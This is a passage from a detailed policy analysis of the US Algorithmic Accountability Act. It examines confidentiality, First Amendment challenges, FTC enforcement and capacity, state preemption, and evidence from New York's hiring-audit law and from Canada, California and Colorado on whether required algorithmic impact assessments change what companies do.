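Section 4(c), which lets a company keep the rest of its assessment to itself, would protect candour less than it seems to, because it means only that this bill does not require disclosure. Section 9(a)(2)(C) would preserve the FTC's other powers, which include demanding documents in an investigation, and section 9(b)(3) would do the same for state attorneys general. An applicant who sued a landlord under housing law could ask the judge to order the landlord to hand over its assessment, and American courts have seldom let companies withhold documents merely because the documents are self-critical. A careful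 lawyer would therefore tell the landlord to write every page as if an opponent in a lawsuit might read it. Since the assessment would be only partly secret, the FTC might do better to publish the main counts after a year's delay, which would give companies time to fix what they found.

### The compelled-speech objection

A company might refuse to write the reports, because the First Amendment also protects a right not to speak. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that courts apply when a law forces someone to say something. Under strict scrutiny, the default, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and laws rarely survive. Under intermediate scrutiny, which applies to commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The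 most lenient test, named after the 1985 case *Zauderer*, applies to commercial disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws survive it.

The leading case on impact assessments is *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Under a California law on children's privacy, online businesses had to report on whether a service that children were likely to use could harm them before launching it. The businesses had to consider eight factors, including exposure to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, and make a timed plan to reduce any risk before children could use the service. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued.

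California argued that the reports were confidential and expressed no message. The court replied that the First Amendment can apply even when a company speaks only to the government. It also found that the law made businesses into censors, citing the state's own example of a pupil who researches eating disorders and is then shown more material about them. A business cannot say whether this is a risk without deciding which of that material is harmful. The court applied strict scrutiny and held that the requirement would probably fail, because California could have encouraged voluntary content filters, educated parents or relied on existing criminal law. The ruling was on a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit noted in a second opinion in March 2026 that the requirement remained blocked.

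Like the California law, the bill would require a company to write a report before launch, identify likely harms, and try to reduce the serious ones. Most of the report would be confidential, but confidentiality did not save the California law. The law professor Eric Goldman, who filed a brief in that case, called impact assessments a "pro-censorship regulatory tool" in his blog post *Ninth Circuit Strikes Down Key Part of the CA Age-Appropriate Design Code* (2024). He thought the opinion cast doubt on the assessments in other privacy and AI laws.

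In its opinion, the court called the fear that its reasoning threatened other assessment laws "misguided". It wrote that a duty to measure and disclose "certain types of risks" to the government "might not create a problem", and that the problem was measuring children's exposure to disfavoured speech. A landlord's report would concern who gets a flat. The landlord could count rejected applicants and correct false eviction records without deciding which opinions are harmful or censoring anyone.

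Job advertisements are a harder case. If the FTC decided that showing a vacancy mostly to young men affects "access to" employment, the duty to attempt a remedy could change what a platform shows its users. That would make the bill more like the California law, though courts protect advertisements less than other speech.

Later rulings leave the law unsettled. In March 2026 a federal judge refused xAI's request to block the California law that requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reproduces much of his opinion. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models, and applied intermediate scrutiny. But he also found "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win. *Can California force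 AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on 18 November to reverse him, and that the court had not ruled ten days later.

The judge's reasoning fits the bill's public repository better than its summary reports. An applicant could use the repository to choose a landlord, but customers wouldn't see the confidential reports to the FTC. Companies want the reports kept secret for commercial reasons, but that secrecy might make them harder to defend as commercial speech. In the children's case, the Ninth Circuit thought that confidentiality eased the burden on businesses but made the reports less useful for informing the public.

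Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments, and give assessments of possible bias as an example of what is hard to defend. By that standard, some of the bill's requirements would be easier to defend than others. Data sources and test results are facts. A "likely material negative impact" is partly an opinion, and section 5(1)(F) would require a plain opinion from a company on whether some uses of its system "ought to be prohibited". The distinction may also help explain a Ninth Circuit ruling of November 2026, reported in Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk.

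The FTC could reduce the danger by asking companies for counts of approvals and errors in each group, and not asking whether the system is fair. The core of the summary report would then have a good chance of surviving a court challenge. If a court struck down the items that rely more on opinion, the rest might stand, although the bill has no clause to that effect.

Cases from other states may settle more. Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice Advances Free Speech Challenge to Maryland ‘Kids Code’* (2025) reported that a challenge to Maryland's children's privacy law, which resembles California's, is going ahead while the law remains in force. The closest comparison is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which requires impact assessments of high-risk systems. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026) describes xAI's lawsuit against it, and Jenner & Block's *DOJ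 Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists compelled speech among the claims. But according to the National Law Review, Colorado's attorney general promised not to enforce the law until the legislature had finished its session and any new rules were complete, which removed the need for a quick decision. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* (2026) recounts how lawmakers then drew up a narrower version that relies more on disclosure.

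### Penalties and lawsuits

Section 9(a)(1) would treat a breach of the bill as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices, so the FTC could seek a civil penalty in court. Without such a rule, the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair practice. The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation, according to *Adjustment of civil monetary penalty amounts* (2025) in the eCFR, a continuously updated online version of federal regulations. The maximum normally rises with inflation each January, but it did not in 2026. A government shutdown prevented publication of the price index for October 2025, and the White House budget office cancelled the year's increases, according to the Federal Maritime Commission's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2026).

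The penalty applies only if the company knew it was breaking the rule or the breach should have been obvious, according to Mondaq's *Show Me the Money*, a law firm's article on recent FTC settlements. A landlord that ignored the filing deadline would struggle to claim it didn't know it was breaking the rule, but one that chose a poor proxy for race might be able to, unless the FTC had already published guidance against using that proxy.

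Under the FTC's statute, each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate breach. If the landlord submitted its summary report 90 days late, the maximum penalty would be about $4.8 million, or 8% of its annual receipts. A vendor with $8 million in receipts would face the same maximum, which is 60% of its receipts. Courts must consider a company's ability to pay, so neither would be likely to pay that much. The FTC could also ask a court to compensate consumers injured by a breach, but it would struggle to show that a late report had deprived anyone of a flat.

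State attorneys general and other state-authorised officials could sue in federal court on behalf of their state's residents. They would normally have to send the FTC a copy of the complaint first. The FTC could join the case but could not block it. Unlike some federal consumer laws, the bill has no clause that would stop a state from suing while an FTC case was pending. An attorney general could therefore enforce the rules when the FTC did not.

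A state attorney general would be at a disadvantage because section 7(b)(3) gives only federal agencies access to the summary reports. Section 10 directs the FTC to coordinate with state regulators, which might lead it to share the reports, but nothing expressly requires that. Without them, she would have the repository, residents' complaints and whatever she obtained by subpoena. She also couldn't do much if the FTC never issued the rules.

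Section 3(a)(1)(B) would make it unlawful for anyone to "knowingly provide substantial assistance" to a covered entity in breaking the rules. This could apply to people whom the size thresholds exclude. A consultant who invented test results for the landlord would be liable however small her firm. A vendor with $3 million in receipts that declined to answer the landlord's questions probably would not be liable, because declining to answer provides little assistance and the landlord can comply by recording what it could not find out. Unlike the FTC's telemarketing rule, the bill does not cover helpers who deliberately avoid learning of a violation, so a consultant who avoided asking where the landlord's figures came from might escape liability.

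The bill gives individuals no right to sue, and federal courts rarely infer one that Congress did not write. An applicant could complain to the FTC or her state attorney general, or bring a claim under an existing law such as the Fair Housing Act. She may also have one indirect route to court, because some states' consumer protection statutes let people sue over practices that break federal consumer protection rules, and section 11 would leave those statutes in force. But it is doubtful that a missing assessment would count as an injury to her.

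Leaving out private suits protects companies from class actions over paperwork. It also leaves enforcement entirely to officials, who may have other priorities.

### Whether the FTC could do the work

Section 8 would create a Bureau of Technology inside the FTC, headed by a chief technologist. The FTC's chair would have to appoint at least 50 people to it within two years of enactment, with backgrounds ranging from machine learning and statistics to civil rights, and could hire them outside the usual civil service rules. The chair could also appoint 25 more people to the division that enforces consumer protection orders, but would not have to. The bill authorises "such sums as are necessary" for both groups, but Congress would have to provide the money in a separate law.

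Seventy-five people would be a noticeable addition to the FTC, whose chairman told Congress in 2025 that he aimed to cut its staff from about 1,300 to about 1,100, but they would still be few for the job. If companies filed 20,000 summary reports a year, which is plausible for a law that covers every large employer's hiring software, each of the 75 would have to read about 267, or more than one every working day. Many would also have other duties, such as building the repository, writing guidance and helping with lawsuits. The FTC would have to use software to sort the reports and have staff read the few that looked worst, which is another reason to put counts in fixed fields.

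The FTC's policy is a larger obstacle to enforcement than its size. By deciding in August 2026 to drop disparate-impact cases, the present commissioners rejected the main use an enforcer would make of the reports. In December 2025 the FTC also cancelled its 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because it considered the order an undue burden on innovation. An agency with these views could meet every deadline in the bill and still write rules that require little of companies.

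A Supreme Court ruling has made the FTC less likely to change course within a presidency. The FTC normally has five commissioners, no more than three from one party, but President Trump fired its two Democrats in March 2025, as the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC* reported. One of them, Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, sued. Since 1914, the law had allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office". Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that she was told only that her service did not fit the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled against her 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter*. It held the limits on removal unconstitutional and overruled the 1935 precedent that had upheld them, according to Venable's *Supreme Court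 Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners* (2026).

The sponsors wrote the bill when FTC commissioners still had that protection from dismissal, and they left the agency an unusual number of choices, from the meaning of "access to" to the contents of the repository. A president could now dismiss commissioners for making those choices in a way he disliked. The next president could dismiss commissioners for the opposite choices, so companies might prepare for one set of rules and then face another. Some of the FTC's duties would hold whoever was president. A court could order the agency to issue the rules if it missed the deadline, for example, but courts almost never order an agency to bring a particular case.

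As of December 2026, the FTC could probably collect the reports and run a website if it had the money, but it seems unlikely to use the reports to challenge companies over unequal performance.

### A bill that would forbid discrimination

The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, Clarke's other bill, relies much less on the FTC. It would forbid companies to use or sell algorithms that discriminate in important decisions, including those that have unequal effects without adequate justification. It would also require independent auditors to help evaluate the algorithms, and it would let individuals sue.

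Under the civil rights bill, a rejected applicant from Group B could sue the landlord over the 14-point gap, and the landlord would have to justify its screen or change it. She would have no claim under the Algorithmic Accountability Act. Private lawsuits could therefore enforce the civil rights bill even if the FTC lost interest, as long as people had the evidence and money to sue.

The applicant would have trouble proving her case because she sees only her own rejection, and she needs the results for thousands of others to show a pattern. The Algorithmic Accountability Act would require the landlord to generate those results, and a court could then order it to hand them over. In that respect, the two bills would work better together than either would alone. But they also conflict, because a landlord that expects lawsuits has more reason to test less thoroughly and keep fewer records.

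The civil rights bill would also be harder to pass. It would put disparate-impact theory, which the administration has spent 2025 and 2026 removing from federal rules, into new legislation. And it would allow private lawsuits, which have been a sticking point in Congress's attempts at a general privacy law.

### State laws and federal preemption

Under section 11, the bill would not preempt, or override, "any State, tribal, city, or local law", so states and cities could set stricter rules. New York City could keep requiring bias audits of hiring tools, and a state could ban a system that the bill would only require a company to study. A company that operates in many states might have to satisfy several laws at once. The bill has no provision for accepting one assessment under all of them, though section 10 directs the FTC to work with state regulators towards "consistent regulatory treatment".

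Some federal politicians have tried to block state AI laws. A proposed ten-year ban on such laws failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it from a budget bill. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025) reported that an attempt to use the annual defence bill to preempt state laws also appeared to have failed that December. President Trump had declared in November that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard", and he issued an executive order to that end a month later, according to *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026).

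IAPP's *Renewed push to preempt US state AI laws gains steam* describes a draft of the order that would have set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and directed the FTC to explain how its own statute overrides state laws on deception. The signed order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states with AI laws it considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that this effort had stalled in the courts by June 2026.

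An executive order cannot cancel a state law, since only the Constitution, treaties and valid federal law can override one. The privacy group EPIC has opposed each federal move on this ground, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in late November. The administration therefore needs Congress to override state laws. In March 2026 the White House published a framework in which it urged lawmakers to preempt state laws on developers' liability and not to create a new federal rulemaking agency, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV OnPoint* (2026). In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft Great American AI Act. Its main proposal is to preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

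Supporters of preemption argue that 50 sets of rules burden companies, especially small ones. That is a fair complaint about assessments, because a company pays each time it has to redo one in a different form. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said in a statement carried by ArcaMax that one preemption bill would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling" and stop states from dealing with new harms while Congress stalls.

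The bill's timetable supports him on this point. Its rules could take four years to bind anyone, and a state whose laws Congress had already suspended would have nothing in force in the meantime. It would be fairer to let a federal assessment replace a state one only after the federal rules had taken effect, and only where they required at least as much as the state's.

Section 11 limits only the effect of this bill, so Congress could pass the Algorithmic Accountability Act and then override state laws in another statute. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the Democratic gains in the November 2026 midterms, but thinks the new Congress could produce a federal standard.

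## Whether required assessments change what companies do

New York City, California and Canada already require some organisations to test or assess their automated systems, which gives some idea of how companies might respond to the bill. The argument for the bill has four premises:

1. Companies can find harms by studying their own systems.
2. They will study them honestly if the law requires it.
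3. They will repair the harms they find.
4. The regulator can tell good work from bad.

The bill could do some good even if companies fixed few of the problems they found. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, the legal scholar Selbst (2021) distinguishes two aims of a law like this: to make developers think about harm while they can still change the design, and to produce records that officials and the public can learn from. Selbst expects better design only from companies "motivated by social obligation rather than mere compliance", but he thinks the records would be worth having whatever a company's motives. The records would still have to be reasonably accurate, which requires some honesty from companies.

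### What a company can find out about its own system

Only the companies that build and use a tenant score have the scores and the payment records. Selbst argues that assessments are most useful in situations like this, where the effects are unknown, the people able to estimate them have too little reason to do so, and the public has no other way to find out. Companies do sometimes discover harms by studying their own products. *A relationship and not a thing* describes documents, released with a whistleblower's help, showing that Facebook's researchers had linked features of Instagram to emotional harm in younger users.

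A company can only find what it decides to measure. Metcalf and colleagues (2021) distinguish an "impact", which an assessor constructs and measures, from the harm it stands for. For example, a landlord might measure how many reliable applicants its screening system rejects. The harm might be that a rejected family spends two months in a shelter or a child has to change schools, but the landlord has no data on either. If the landlord alone decides what counts as an impact, it may leave out harms that are hard to measure.

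The bill partly addresses this by listing what companies must examine and telling them to consult people outside the company, who may know about the shelter. Selbst is doubtful about consultation because community groups often lack the money and technical knowledge to take part, and nobody has a good method for deciding who represents them. The FTC could require companies to pay for that help if it read the word "meaningfully" in section 3(b)(1)(G) broadly enough.

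*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that most employers in New York lease their hiring tools, and that neither they nor their auditors can usually inspect the vendor's software and training data. New York's law puts duties only on employers. The bill would improve on this by requiring many vendors to assess their own products. The bill's first premise is fairly safe for harms that appear in a vendor's or customer's data, but much weaker for harms that appear only in applicants' lives.

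### Why a company might avoid looking

A company can be liable for ignoring a danger it knew about, so it may prefer not to know. *A relationship and not a thing* compares this to the conduct of tobacco companies, which knew that smoking was dangerous, hid what they knew and paid for skewed research. A duty to assess would stop a company from refusing to look for dangers, but the company could still look mainly where it expected to find none.

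Even a company with nothing to hide may treat a legal duty as a matter of paperwork. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to anti-discrimination law. As Selbst recounts her work, the law was ambiguous, so employers largely decided for themselves what compliance meant. They set up human resources offices, appointed diversity officers and ran training. These measures often did little to reduce discrimination, yet judges came to treat them as evidence that an employer had obeyed the law. The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in privacy law.

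A landlord could respond to the bill in the same way. It could appoint a head of responsible AI, buy a template, train its staff for an hour and complete all thirteen parts of the assessment every year without changing how it screens tenants. If the FTC checked only that every part was complete, the landlord would pass.

Selbst would reduce this risk by having the law set concrete minimum results and letting companies choose how to exceed them. For example, a law could forbid a screening company to report an eviction unless the date of birth matches the applicant's. An official could check that quickly. The bill sets no such minimum, and adding one would probably require another statute, because the bill gives the FTC clearer authority over what companies study than over the results they must achieve. Selbst also warns that the more a law relies on fixed standards, the more companies will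 see the regulator as an opponent and stop at the minimum.

Some companies do more than the law requires. Selbst cites pulp mills that spent heavily to control bad smells though no law required it. He also cites a study of trucking, where competition left little room for voluntary effort, but companies with large fleets and well-known names were more likely to make the effort. By the same reasoning, a national landlord might take its assessment seriously to protect its name, while a screening vendor that few tenants have heard of would have less reason to. Selbst hopes that other companies would copy the leaders, but they might equally copy whichever template had satisfied the FTC at the lowest cost.

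### New York City's hiring audits

The best evidence of what companies do under a law like this comes from New York City's Local Law 144. Since July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated hiring tools has had to commission an independent audit every year, publish the results on its website and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or gives them high scores. The law doesn't require the audit to show any particular result. A violation can cost an employer $500 to $1,500 a day.

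In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students spend up to 30 minutes per employer searching for these documents as a job seeker might.

| Employers | Number checked | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With New York jobs open at the time | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without New York jobs open at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

The figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Some employers may not use such tools. Others may have sent their notices by email, or posted an audit where the students didn't find it. Most importantly, the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that counts a software score for 30% of its decision, the CV for 35% and the interview for 35% isn't covered, but one that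 gives the same software 40% could be. Outsiders can't see these weights, so they can't tell whether an employer with no visible audit or notice is breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance".

This discretion appears to matter a lot. When the researchers contacted employers with help from Consumer Reports, 23 of the 26 that answered said the law did not apply to them.

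Employers also seem to publish good results and withhold bad ones. The 13 different audit reports in the study contained 386 impact ratios, which are each group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. Only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for a possible problem under the four-fifths rule. Yet in a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024), auditors said in interviews that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below it. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in New York had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search.

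Hiding an audit can be a rational choice. An employer risks at most $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants bring a much larger discrimination claim.

The bill would avoid some of these problems. A system is covered if its result is "a basis" for the decision, so the 30% score would count. Companies would have to send their results to the FTC and could not remove them later if they changed their minds. The maximum daily penalty would be about 35 times as high. But each company would still be the first to decide whether the bill applied to it, and one that wrongly decided it was exempt would be missing from the repository. New York's experience suggests that the FTC should expect many such companies and look for them, for instance by comparing vendors' customer lists with the reports it receives.

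### From findings to repairs

New York's law does not require companies to fix the problems their audits find, so the city's experience can't show whether they do. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected 116 audits, published in 44 reports up to November 2024. They found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Even for those 13, they could not tell whether a change in the results came from better software, because the reports often used different data or did not identify the version of the tool. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

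Critics doubt that required assessments lead companies to fix harmful systems. *Against AI Half Measures*, by Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, argues that industry has repeatedly turned audits and assessments into box-checking, and that a checklist is too weak to outweigh the money companies can make from harmful systems. Environmental law gives this view some support. Congress gave the National Environmental Policy Act ambitious goals for protecting nature, but in 1980 the Supreme Court called it "essentially procedural". Selbst concludes that American courts would probably read a law on algorithmic assessments the same way.

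Unlike the environmental act and New York's law, section 3(b)(1)(H) of the bill expressly requires companies to attempt a remedy. Nobody has tested this duty, and a court that regards assessments as procedural might accept almost any recorded effort as an attempt.

There is better evidence that companies fix problems when outsiders publicize them. In 2018, the study *Gender Shades* named three companies whose face analysis software made far more mistakes about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned men. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the software for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that all three companies had reduced the gap. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says that outside audits like *Gender Shades* have been pivotal in drawing attention to such harms.

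In that study, customers could read and compare results that named each company, whereas under the bill only the FTC would see most results. The study therefore supports publishing the figures, but the missing audits in New York show that companies may hide figures they have to publish themselves. Having the FTC publish the figures after a delay would address both the lack of public results and the risk that companies hide them.

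### Whether a regulator can tell good work from bad

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, called New York City's enforcement of its hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller criticised how the city handled complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. State auditors looked at 32 companies and identified 17 possible breaches, whereas the city had identified one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

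These were mostly failures to notice that something was missing, and judging the quality of an audit is harder. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that New York's rules leave the auditor to decide how to examine the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Some auditors used that freedom badly. Gerchick and colleagues found an audit whose applicant scores came from a random number generator, and another whose test data gave every group the same selection rate. Neither audit gives useful evidence of how the tool treats real applicants. One auditor gave tools a "pass" even where it did not know the race or sex of most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

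Missing information can change the result of an honest audit too. Suppose a tool selects 250 of the 500 applicants known to belong to one group, or 50%, and 55% of the most successful group, for an impact ratio of 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not give their race. If all of them belonged to the first group, the ratio would be 0.76 if the tool rejected them all (250 of 600 selected, or 42%) and 1.06 if it selected them all (350 of 600, or 58%).

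Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how many applicants' details were missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8, but this is unlikely because the applicants with missing details will rarely all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these applicants were split between groups in the same proportions as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Some information about race or sex was missing from 83% of all audits, so a regulator that looked only at the published ratios would often be misled.

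WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city's consumer and worker protection department has more money and staff. It also reports that the department is enforcing the law more aggressively under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the FTC. The alert covers the department's work as a whole, so it doesn't show that the hiring audits have improved.

The bill would give the FTC several advantages that New York lacked. After spending hundreds of hours finding and copying audits, Gerchick and colleagues recommend collecting them centrally in a standard machine-readable format and keeping old versions. The bill would do much of this by requiring companies to report to the FTC every year in the agency's format. The FTC could also ban invented test scores and require companies to state how many people's details were missing. These simple rules would have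 caught some of the worst audits in New York. The FTC might still lack the staff or the will to judge harder cases.

In environmental law, courts provide a second check. *A relationship and not a thing* explains that opponents of a project can ask a judge whether the assessment ignored an important effect, used inadequate methods or should have led the agency to choose a less harmful plan. It argues that without this public pressure, a regulator will gradually adopt the priorities of the companies it oversees. The bill gives individuals no right to sue. Adding that right might not be enough, because the Supreme Court has held that a bare procedural violation does not entitle someone to sue in federal court. A rejected tenant, for example, would have to show that a poor assessment had harmed her in particular.

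Hiring outside auditors is a weaker substitute. Selbst warns that independent assessors would depend on the companies they assess for income and would benefit from a reputation for being friendly. New York's auditors were legally independent, but one of them passed everything it audited.

### Canada, California and Colorado

Since 2020, Canada has required federal departments to complete an assessment, in the form of a long questionnaire, before automating decisions about the public. The answers place the system at one of four levels, and higher levels bring stricter duties. At the top two, a person must make the final decision. This is close to the minimum standards that Selbst recommends, because a high score has consequences that a department can't avoid through argument.

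Departments also have to publish the results. By early 2024 they had published fewer than 20, although researchers at Western University in Ontario had counted about 300 automated tools in federal use. The rule probably did not cover many of those tools, because they were older or did not make decisions about anyone, so, as in New York, the gap does not show how many departments broke it. Selbst cites a 2021 newspaper report in which Canada's privacy commissioner said that National Defence had skirted the rules in using AI. The government's own reviews have led it to change the rules, including by extending them in 2023 to systems used on its staff.

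Canada's experience is better evidence about whether organizations do required assessments than about whether they do them honestly, because government departments have neither a company's profit motive nor its legal risks. If departments overlook an assessment that their own government requires, companies will probably overlook one too.

California's rules are the closest to the bill. They took effect on 1 January 2026 and require companies covered by the state's privacy law to assess the risks before they use personal data in certain ways, including for automated decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education and healthcare. As under the bill, a company keeps the full assessment and sends the regulator a short account of it. A senior manager must also attest to the filing under penalty of perjury, which gives the manager a strong reason to read it. Companies have until the end of 2027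 to assess uses that began before the rules took effect, and the first filings are due by 1 April 2028. As of December 2026, companies are already assessing new uses of data, but the regulator has no filings that anyone could use to judge the quality of those assessments.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would have given companies that prefer not to know about harm a reason to look for it. The act would have required them to assess high-risk systems every year and take reasonable care against discrimination, and they could have defended themselves in court by using the assessments as evidence of that care. The legislature postponed the act from February to June 2026, and the state then held off enforcing it while lawmakers drew up the narrower version. Colorado has therefore produced no evidence about the effects of required assessments.

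### What assessments cost

The most detailed official cost estimate comes from California. In 2024 the state's privacy agency estimated that its proposed rules would cost roughly 52,000 businesses a total of about $3.5 billion in the first year, an average of about $67,000 each. After narrowing the rules in 2025, the agency reduced the estimate to about $1.2 billion. Both forecasts depend on assumptions about how many companies have to comply, how many hours the work takes and what those hours cost. They also cover more than assessments, and a large part of the first estimate was for cybersecurity audits, which the bill would not require.

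The figures also do not transfer to the bill because California's law covers smaller companies and applies to some uses of data, such as selling it, that involve no decision about anyone. Both differences raise the total. However, the bill requires more in each assessment, including tests of performance across groups, consultation and a summary report before a company deploys any new system. It would probably cover fewer companies and cost each of them more, but nobody can say how much more until the FTC writes the rules.

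Overlapping laws would add to the expense. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the rules for employers in that state as increasingly complex, and the bill would add federal requirements without removing any of those rules.

The more serious objection is that the cost of assessments would deter companies from adopting useful systems. For example, an employer's recruiters might wrongly reject 12 of every 100 good applicants, and a new tool might reduce this to 8 and save the company $60,000 a year. If the assessment costs $80,000 a year, the company will keep its recruiters, and 4 good applicants in every 100 will lose an interview because of a law intended to protect them. Something like this has happened in New York, where one employer told Wright and colleagues that it uses automated hiring tools elsewhere but not for jobs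 in the city, to comply with the city's law. Nobody knows whether applicants there were better or worse off as a result.

The usual reply is that companies can share the expense. A vendor that sells to 400 employers can test its software once and give them all the results, so each employer has to assess only its own cut-offs and procedures. Selbst mentions another way to save money, from environmental law, where an agency can write a short assessment instead of a full one if its project follows methods already accepted as safe. The FTC could probably allow something similar under section 4(a). That would keep the cost down for ordinary tools and give companies a reason to choose designs with a good record.

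A defender of the bill could add that some systems should be deterred, since a company that can't afford to check whether its software wrongly rejects people arguably shouldn't use it to reject them. This argument is persuasive for a tool of unknown quality, but less so for the one in the example, which is better than the recruiters it would replace. The objection therefore has some merit, but the FTC could address most of it by making the required work proportionate to the risk.

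### Whether the bill would crowd out stronger laws

Some critics would oppose relying on assessments even if companies did them well. In 2023 the AI Now Institute grouped the 2022 version of the bill with other proposals that, it argued, let companies absorb regulation as a cost of doing business. It thought audits and assessments draw attention away from firm prohibitions and the power of large technology companies. It quoted the researchers Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald, who ask about a system that works perfectly, "would it be just?" For example, an assessment could show that a landlord's screening tool predicts missed rent equally well for every group without anyone asking whether a payment missed six years ago should keep a family out of an apartment.

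Hartzog and colleagues are less hostile. They call transparency and work on bias vital and consider audits and assessments necessary, but they think lawmakers who stop there will give people a false impression of safety. They want duties of loyalty and care towards the people whose data companies use, outright bans on the most dangerous systems, and a right for individuals to sue. Illinois has gone some way in this direction. Since January 2026 its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) notes, so an employer there can break the law through what its software does as well as by failing to produce required documentation.

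Selbst agrees that assessments are not enough. He defends them as a first step, because a legislature that sets firm rules without knowing how the systems behave will make mistakes and meet more resistance. But he admits that reformers may get only one chance, and a modest law could use it up.

Whether required assessments change what companies do should depend on what people already know. People already know that a tenant score leaves out housing vouchers. If legislators think that is wrong, they can forbid it without another study, and section 11 of the bill would leave states free to do so. Assessments are much more useful where the facts are unknown. For example, legislators could not write a sensible rule about how often a score may wrongly reject older applicants when no one outside the industry knows how often that happens now.

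### Which parts of the bill the evidence tests

| Feature of the bill | Nearest evidence | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Companies decide at first whether they are covered | New York's missing audits; Canada's small number of published assessments | Many companies would not report unless the FTC looked for them |
| Companies choose their test data | Random scores and missing details in New York | The FTC would need firm rules about data |
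| The FTC collects reports in one format | The hundreds of hours researchers spent on New York's scattered audits | A clear improvement |
| Companies send confidential results to a regulator | California, from April 2028 | Untested |
| Companies assess the whole procedure, including staff | New York's audits cover only the tool | Untested |
| Vendors and their customers both assess | New York's duties fall only on employers | Untested |
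| Companies must attempt to remedy serious harms | No comparable duty in New York | Untested |

New York's record is discouraging, but it comes from a law that required companies to publish potentially embarrassing figures but not to improve them. The bill would require companies to report the figures privately and try to improve them, which might lead to more honest reports and more fixes. But the reports might also be just as poor as New York's, and because they would be confidential, researchers could not expose their flaws as they did in New York.

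## Which health systems and organisations would be covered

The bill would apply the same thirteen-part assessment to a hospital's software as to a landlord's. It has no medical chapter and does not use the words "patient", "doctor" or "hospital". Section 2(8)(F) of the U.S. Senate text lists "healthcare, including mental healthcare, dental, or vision" as one of the eight fields the bill covers. Fertility clinics come under another field, family planning, which includes "reproductive services".

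Some medical writers describe the bill as more focused on healthcare than it is. In *Large Language Models and User Trust*, a paper on doctors' use of language models, Choudhury and Chaudhry (2024) write that the bill reflects an understanding of the challenges AI poses in decision-making, "particularly in health care". They call its implications for language models in healthcare "profound". To illustrate the transparency they want, they imagine a model that gives the medical literature and patient data behind each diagnosis it suggests, so that the doctor can check them. They also introduce a second bill, the Artificial Intelligence Accountability Act, but then refer only to "the act", which makes it hard to tell which bill they mean.

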